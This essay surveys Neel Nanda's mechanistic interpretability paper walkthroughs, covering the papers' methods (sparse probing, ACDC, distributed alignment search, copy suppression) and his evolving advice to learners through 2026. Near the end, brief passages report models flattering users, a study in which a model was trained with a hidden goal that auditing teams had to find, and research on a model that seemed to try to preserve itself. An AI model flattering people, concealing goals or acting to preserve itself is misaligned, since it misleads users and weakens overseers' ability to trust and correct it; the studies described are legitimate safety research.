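The June 2023 interview, with Wes Gurnee, is about *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023), which extended the study of superposition from toy models to real language models. The paper examined how these models spread features over their neurons. It used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a feature, such as whether a text is in French, from the activations of at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough, it may be dedicated to that feature, but if the probe needs several, the feature may be in superposition. The paper tested more than 100 features on seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

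Several neurons that are unreliable individually can together detect a phrase reliably. For example, the team found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security", but each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations distinguishes "social security" almost perfectly. This works well for phrases because only one pair of words can occupy a given place in the text, which limits interference.

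The French neuron, by contrast, appears to have a single function. Switching it off in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that any neuron has only one meaning, since that would require ruling out very rare triggers in billions of words.

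A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers shows how a probe can mislead. It scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the usual measure of accuracy, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were so rare in the probe's test data that the mistake hardly affected the score. This example is the paper's best warning about its own method, and it appears in the case studies, which Nanda later advised readers to concentrate on while skimming the probing method.

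### Arthur Conmy on automating the search

Conmy had been a guest on the IOI video, which covered a circuit that he and his co-authors found by hand. He had helped to automate that search by the time he returned on 29 August. In *Paper Walkthrough*, Nanda (2023) presents the three parts as an interview combined with a reading of the paper. He and Conmy discuss what researchers should take from the paper, the details of the algorithm, the older methods it competes with, and how to tell whether an interpretability method works.

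Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide circuit research into three stages. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. They decide which parts of the model to treat as units. Then they run a long series of patching experiments to strip away everything unnecessary. The algorithm, ACDC, takes over the last stage:

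1. Draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Set a threshold τ.
2. Starting at the output, take one incoming edge and replace what passes along it with its value from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the behaviour.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from those of the intact model.
4. If cutting the edge has increased that distance by less than τ, delete it for good. Otherwise restore it.
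5. After testing every edge into that node, go on to the next node back, until none are left.

The distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If G is the full model, H the graph so far and H′ the graph with one more edge cut, the rule is to delete the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

If τ is 0.01, a cut that raises the distance from 0.050 to 0.053 is permanent, and one that would raise it from 0.053 to 0.090 is reversed. The threshold limits the increase from each cut but not the total increase, so a hundred cuts that each add 0.003 would add 0.3.

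The best result was on a task where GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

ACDC did less well elsewhere. On two tiny transformers with a known algorithm, it performed poorly with corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when the team replaced activations with zeros. It also tended to miss the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, because if the score is how strongly the model prefers the right name, removing a head that works against that name improves the score. Scoring by KL divergence helped only at very small thresholds.

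A deeper problem with the evaluation is that Conmy and colleagues scored the algorithm against published circuits, which are themselves incomplete and probably contain edges that don't belong. An algorithm would score lower for finding something real that humans had missed. They therefore also compared how well circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's behaviour, which doesn't depend on the published circuits being correct.

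The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, but faster methods soon followed. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, teach it alongside attribution patching, which Nanda had developed mostly while at Anthropic. It estimates the effect of copying an activation from prompt A into a run on prompt B:

estimated effect = (activation on A − activation on B) · gradient on B

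The gradient measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. Nanda writes in the 2024 list that the important thing about ACDC is that the search can be automated at all, and that readers can skip most of the "gory details".

*MechRL* (2026) notes that the faster methods still have to search from scratch for each new behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges, and the same agent then found circuits for behaviours outside its training without a new search.

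### Distributed Alignment Search and Copy Suppression

Nanda's 2024 list links to walkthroughs of two more papers but gives no dates or guests for them. He had heard that some people found the first paper, on Distributed Alignment Search, impenetrable but the video easy. The idea is simpler than its notation. Ordinary patching swaps whole neurons or heads, but a model may store a piece of information across several neurons.

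Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a two-neuron network that computes "x₁ and x₂":

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is over 1.8. On the input (0, 1), h₁ and h₂ are −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. One way to try to change only x₁ from 0 to 1 is to copy h₁ from the second run into the first. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false" and the network appears to have no separate record of x₁. But rotating the pair of activations back by 20° gives two coordinates that are exactly x₁ and x₂. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first, then rotating forward again, gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

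In a real network nobody knows the rotation, so the method learns it by gradient descent while leaving the network unchanged. In one task, the network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both unmatched. Swapping values along the learned directions had the predicted effect up to 100% of the time, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by direct search.

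Nanda considers learning which directions to patch the crucial idea and the rest of the paper unnecessary. Citing later work by Aleksander Makelov and Georg Lange, he warns that gradient descent can combine a direction that tracks the information but has no effect with one that has an effect but normally never changes. Patching the two together changes the answer, even though the model was not using that combination. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related problem, where their search could find directions that appeared to work even in an untrained network if its hidden layer was large enough.

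The other video returns to the negative name mover, the head that lowers the score of a word the model is about to repeat. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) try to explain everything this head does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", the head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's weights fit this explanation, since for 85% of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

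To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, and 76.9% of the effect remained. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2%, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in the output. The team could find no example of the head doing anything else, and Nanda writes that he doesn't know how to interpret the remaining 23.1%.

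### The series in one table

The dates up to March 2023 come from the index of Nanda's blog. Dashes mark details missing from both the index and the 2024 list.

| Date | Paper | With | Parts and known length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Oct 2022 | A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits | alone | 1, nearly 3 hours |
| 7 Nov 2022 | Interpretability in the Wild | Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien | 2, the first about an hour |
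| 22 Nov 2022 | In-context Learning and Induction Heads | Charles Frye | part 1 of a planned 2 |
| 27 Dec 2022 | Toy Models of Superposition | Jess Smith | 1 |
| 12 Mar 2023 | Progress Measures for Grokking (replication in code) | Jess Smith | 3, the first over half an hour |
| Apr 2023 | Progress Measures for Grokking (reading) | — | 3 |
| Jun 2023 | Finding Neurons in a Haystack | Wes Gurnee | 3 |
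| 29 Aug 2023 | Automated Circuit Discovery | Arthur Conmy | 3 |
| 2023–24 | Distributed Alignment Search | — | — |
| 2023–24 | Copy Suppression | — | — |

Nanda is an author of five of these nine papers, and Conmy of three. The series is a good guide to what one circle of researchers was working on, but a learner who wants a view of the field from outside that circle will need other sources.

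## How learners have used the videos, and how Nanda's advice has changed (2022–2026)

Nanda announced the first video in an October 2022 post, and the comments below it contain the most detailed feedback on the format. One commenter, a master's student in AI with a background in mathematics, had tried to read "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" before and got little out of it. After going through it again with the video for a reading group, the student felt they understood the overall results pretty well. They found it most helpful to hear which parts of the mathematics mattered and which, like the tensor products, did not.

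Another commenter called the video fantastic but still didn't fully understand the paper, and planned to rewatch at least parts of the video. They asked for a drawing tablet or typed formulas to make the mathematical annotations clearer, and for more on induction heads, the part they had most trouble following. The second request matters more, since induction heads are among the ideas Nanda most wants readers of the paper to understand.

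Both comments come from people who liked the video enough to write about it. Nobody tested what they had learned, and the student also had help from a reading group.

There is less feedback from later years. One reader commented on Nanda's September 2025 guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, that they had been "diving into" language models and interpretability since coming across one of his videos. They were busy with children and probably wouldn't apply to his mentoring programme, but they meant to keep learning because it was fun.

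### Audience and recommendations

In late March 2025, two years after Nanda posted it, the first part of the modular addition replication had 4,379 views and 109 likes, and his channel had 6,760 subscribers. In an interview published in September 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said the framework video had about 30,000 views and was one of the most popular on his channel.

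The second figure is a round number from memory, and neither figure measures how many people watched to the end. 30,000 is more than four times the number of subscribers, so many of those views probably came from people who didn't follow the channel. It is also a lot for a field with hundreds of researchers. Part of the gap between the two videos must come from Nanda's own guides, which recommended the framework video to newcomers for years. The replication is also harder to follow because viewers need to understand code.

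Other people have recommended the videos too. The Inside View's 2023 interview, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, introduces him as a DeepMind researcher also known for his YouTube channel. A practical introduction to the field on a personal website recommends starting with ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, then watching Nanda's walkthroughs to build intuition, then reading Anthropic's papers and replicating results. In notes on the framework of Elhage and colleagues, a student credits Nanda with pointing to the superposition paper, possibly in the video. Recommendations like these show that people value the videos, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone learned from them.

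One learner's notes suggest that some people who could use the framework video now take another route. The learner was working through the 2025 guide and kept the notes on a personal page titled *Neel Nanda's tutorial*. Beside the framework paper, the learner wrote "Kind of too complicated for me right now", and the next step on the list was coding a small transformer with Nanda's template. Nanda made the first video for readers in this position, but the guide suggests using a language model for help with the paper.

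### Cheap to make, slow to watch

Nanda doesn't apologise for the videos' length or lack of polish, the obvious objections to the format. "I did no editing, put it on YouTube. People were into this," he told 80,000 Hours about the framework video. He offered it as an example of the lesson he most wanted listeners to remember, that "you can just do things", even slightly odd ones, if little can go wrong. He describes himself as a perfectionist, and had earlier tried to break the habit by writing a blog post every day for a month.

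A rough recording leaves viewers with work that the maker could have done. If an evening of editing had cut ten minutes of digression from the framework video, and only 1,000 people ever watched the whole thing, the editing would have saved them 167 hours in total. But Nanda recorded the video when he had no energy for harder work, so the alternative was probably no video. Chapter lists, like the one he added to the replication, partly make up for the length and take little effort to make.

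Nanda gives nearly the opposite advice about papers. He told 80,000 Hours that after months on a project, everything is clear to the researchers and to nobody else, so they should show other people a draft and first fix whatever confuses them. They should also build the paper around the few ideas that readers will remember. An unprepared recording skips both steps, which may be why the commenter got stuck on induction heads. A walkthrough needs this preparation less than a paper does, though, because its viewers have already decided that the paper is worth several hours and can stop the video to reread a passage.

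Nanda has been asking other researchers to make videos like these since 2022, apparently without much success. In a comment under *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, evidently written by Nanda about eighteen months after the list came out, he says the list took him five to ten hours. He thinks experienced researchers could make such material fairly easily and help newcomers a great deal, but typically don't because they are busy. He hadn't found time to update the list himself, though he thought even a year of use had justified the effort.

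The closest thing to a successor is *The most complex model we actually understand*, a video by the YouTube channel Welch Labs, which is outside the field. It explains the modular addition network in a little over half an hour, and its chapters cover the trigonometric identity and excluded loss, one of the two progress measures. Nanda discussed his work with the makers, and the description thanks him and links to his starter guide. For viewers who want only the main idea, the video is a much shorter introduction than either of Nanda's own three-part series on the same paper. However, it is a produced explainer, so viewers don't hear an author's doubts as he talks through the paper.

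### Three guides, and less room for the paper walkthroughs

Nanda wrote three main guides for learners between 2022 and 2025. Each leaves less room for watching someone read a paper.

| Guide | Advice on coding | Paper walkthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Starter guide, December 2022 | at least a third of learning time | watch three of them before going deep into the papers |
| Reading list, July 2024 | be able to code a basic transformer before reading the framework paper | watch the framework video after reading the paper |
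| Researcher guide, September 2025 | start at once, and finish the basics within a month | one line about the YouTube channel |

In the starter guide, which he later revised, Nanda set a test for each step. For general machine learning, learners should be able to write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For transformers, they should complete a template notebook with automatic tests, without copying and pasting, to produce a working GPT-2. For tools, they should work through a tutorial for TransformerLens, his software library, and understand 80% of the solutions. The first half of the framework paper was optional reading at the transformer step, and the walkthrough was the main aid to it.

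After that, learners could build on a paper, try an open problem or read around the field. Nanda recommended that those reading around the field watch the walkthroughs of the framework, induction heads and IOI papers before digging too deep into the papers. By 2024 he recommended reading first, at least for the framework paper. The later advice seems better for a three-hour commentary, because viewers who have already been confused by a passage know what to listen for. The master's student who praised the video had also tried the paper first.

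The two transformer tutorials, which teach the architecture without following a paper, have kept their place in Nanda's advice better than the paper readings have. In the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which he wrote for a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, he marks the first tutorial as important. It spends an hour on what a transformer is. In the second, he implements GPT-2 from scratch in an hour and a half, and he allows learners another two to eight hours for the accompanying notebook. The guide lists the interview with the IOI authors much further down, as one of two ways to get an overview of that paper. In 2025 he still told learners to start with the two tutorials if they weren't sure what to do.

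The 2025 guide is stricter about moving on. The month for basics means about 200 hours of work, so part-time learners can take longer. Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, followed by sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, the default is to drop the project unless it is going very well. Nanda thinks academics in particular lose months to reading before they write any code. He still wants learners to read at least one paper carefully from start to finish, but to put very little effort into most of the others.

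A reader of *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* asked how long to spend choosing a research area before starting on the basics. Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project would probably teach them more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading. The reader admitted that they kept following links between articles with different advice and got less done as a result. A long video series could easily encourage the same habit.

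Nanda's 2025 guide still lists paper walkthroughs among the channel's contents, along with talks and recordings of him doing research, but he doesn't single out any particular paper walkthrough. He mentions the research recordings twice more, first as examples of tiny exploratory projects and then to show how fast to work, which can mean making a new plot every few minutes. In an early recording, he trains a small model that isn't given the positions of its tokens and has to derive them, then partly reverse-engineers it in real time.

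Nanda probably prefers these recordings because they show exploration, the stage when researchers are still working out which questions to ask. He told 80,000 Hours that this stage often takes up more than half of an interpretability project. Beginners often don't realise that it is a stage, and feel they are failing because they have no hypothesis. A finished paper leaves most of this out. An author reading the paper aloud can add some of it back from memory, but a recording of the research shows the dead ends as they happen.

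### Language models as reading companions

By 2025 Nanda was recommending language models for much of what the readings had offered. For the framework paper, he suggests giving a model the full text and having it write exercises that test the learner's intuitions. He told 80,000 Hours that people who just ask for a summary are too passive, because it is hard to tell whether they have understood it. He prefers to summarise a paper himself and ask the model what he missed.

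Models tend to flatter their users, so Nanda pretends that somebody else wrote the text and asks for brutal criticism. When he did this with one of his own blog posts, the feedback included sections headed "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance". To catch invented facts, he gives one model's answer to a second model, preferably from another company, and asks it to find the flaws. The second model may find too many, which he thinks is better than finding too few.

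Nanda makes an exception for learning to code. He says people doing the ARENA exercises should use a model only as a tutor and write the code themselves, since the purpose is to gain experience.

A model can answer the exact question a reader is stuck on, which a recording from 2022 can't do. The commenter who wanted more examples of induction heads could now ask a model for as many as they liked. But a model can't supply an author's unpublished doubts about a result. Nanda expected this part of the guide to become outdated quickly, and stronger models have already replaced the ones he named in it, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

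### Why the syllabus has dated

The papers have become outdated sooner than the advice to write code. In the 2025 guide, Nanda warns newcomers about fads, meaning topics that are popular for a year or so, in which researchers make some progress and then run into limits. Two of his three examples cover papers from the walkthroughs.

The first is the study of toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on modular addition. He thinks the field has learned the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real language models. The second is the search for circuits by intervening on a model's components, as in the IOI paper. After finding the heads responsible for a task, researchers had no obvious next step, because the heads often lacked a single clear meaning. Nanda still wants people to learn activation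 patching, but he no longer thinks finding another circuit is enough for a paper.

His third example is incremental work on sparse autoencoders. In July 2024 he called them one of the most promising tools in the field. In September 2025 he wrote that they had not transformed the field as he had hoped, though he still recommends them for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for.

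Anyone who learns the subject from the videos also picks up the enthusiasms of 2022 and 2023. Nanda often sees newcomers working on older topics that he considers unproductive. He doesn't mind this in a first practice project, where novelty is unimportant, so he placed his warning about them after that stage of the guide.

He has also changed his mind about the aim behind many of these papers. In 2025 he wrote that the dream of completely reverse-engineering a model into something people can understand "seems basically doomed". He thinks the evidence shows that models have some understandable high-level structure that drives their important actions, and a very long tail of minor heuristics. Researchers can mostly ignore the tail if they want to do something useful with a model, but not if they want guarantees or want to say that they have understood most of the model. The copy suppression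 paper had already found something similar in a single attention head.

According to the summary of Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda, a more modest target of identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, as long as other safety techniques fill the gaps.

Reasoning models create a different problem because they may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. The IOI circuit explains a single pass through a model, which produces one token. A reasoning model chooses each token partly at random, and every choice feeds into the next pass. Gradients can't flow through those choices, so a shortcut like attribution patching can't cover the whole computation.

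One approach that Nanda explored with Paul Bogdan and others works on the model's written reasoning. The researcher removes a sentence, has the model write that part again many times, and compares the answers. If, hypothetically, 90 out of 100 runs reached the right answer with the sentence and only 55 did without it, the sentence would matter. Unlike the methods in the walkthroughs, this approach needs no access to the model's internals.

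Nanda now wants researchers to test whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones. One of his favourite examples is an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team that couldn't see inside the model came second. Nanda calls the result a bit ambiguous but the test fantastic. In another project, he and his collaborators studied why a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself. They started by varying the prompt and reading what the model wrote, and didn't need any more complex methods.

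Arthur Conmy, twice a guest in the walkthroughs, now runs the part of Nanda's group that tries to get interpretability methods into Google's products. That work requires more than an accurate explanation. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a monitor for harmful requests also has to be cheap, rarely flag ordinary traffic, and fit into software that many other engineers depend on. He says academic papers often don't check how a method behaves on ordinary traffic.

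### After the regular series

Nanda stopped making walkthroughs regularly in 2023, the year his job changed. He had joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over the interpretability team when its head stepped down a few months later. He also supervises researchers through MATS, a mentoring programme, usually taking on eight new people about every six months. They work in pairs, and each pair gets an hour and a half with him every week. By 2025 he had mentored about 50 people. Much of the time he might have spent on videos has probably gone into this mentoring, which, unlike a recording, gives a few people advice on their own projects.

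Nanda's more recent recorded explanations are mostly talks and interviews, more about the direction of the field than about single papers. In December 2025, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team had given up its more ambitious goals for reverse engineering. It now chooses tasks that stand in for important safety problems in current models and let researchers measure progress. *Lessons from Neel Nanda*, a collection of his remarks, quotes him as saying on Google DeepMind's podcast in July 2026 that it was increasingly important to understand the "psychology" of a language model, but that people should perhaps be "a bit more realistic" about understanding all the messy details.
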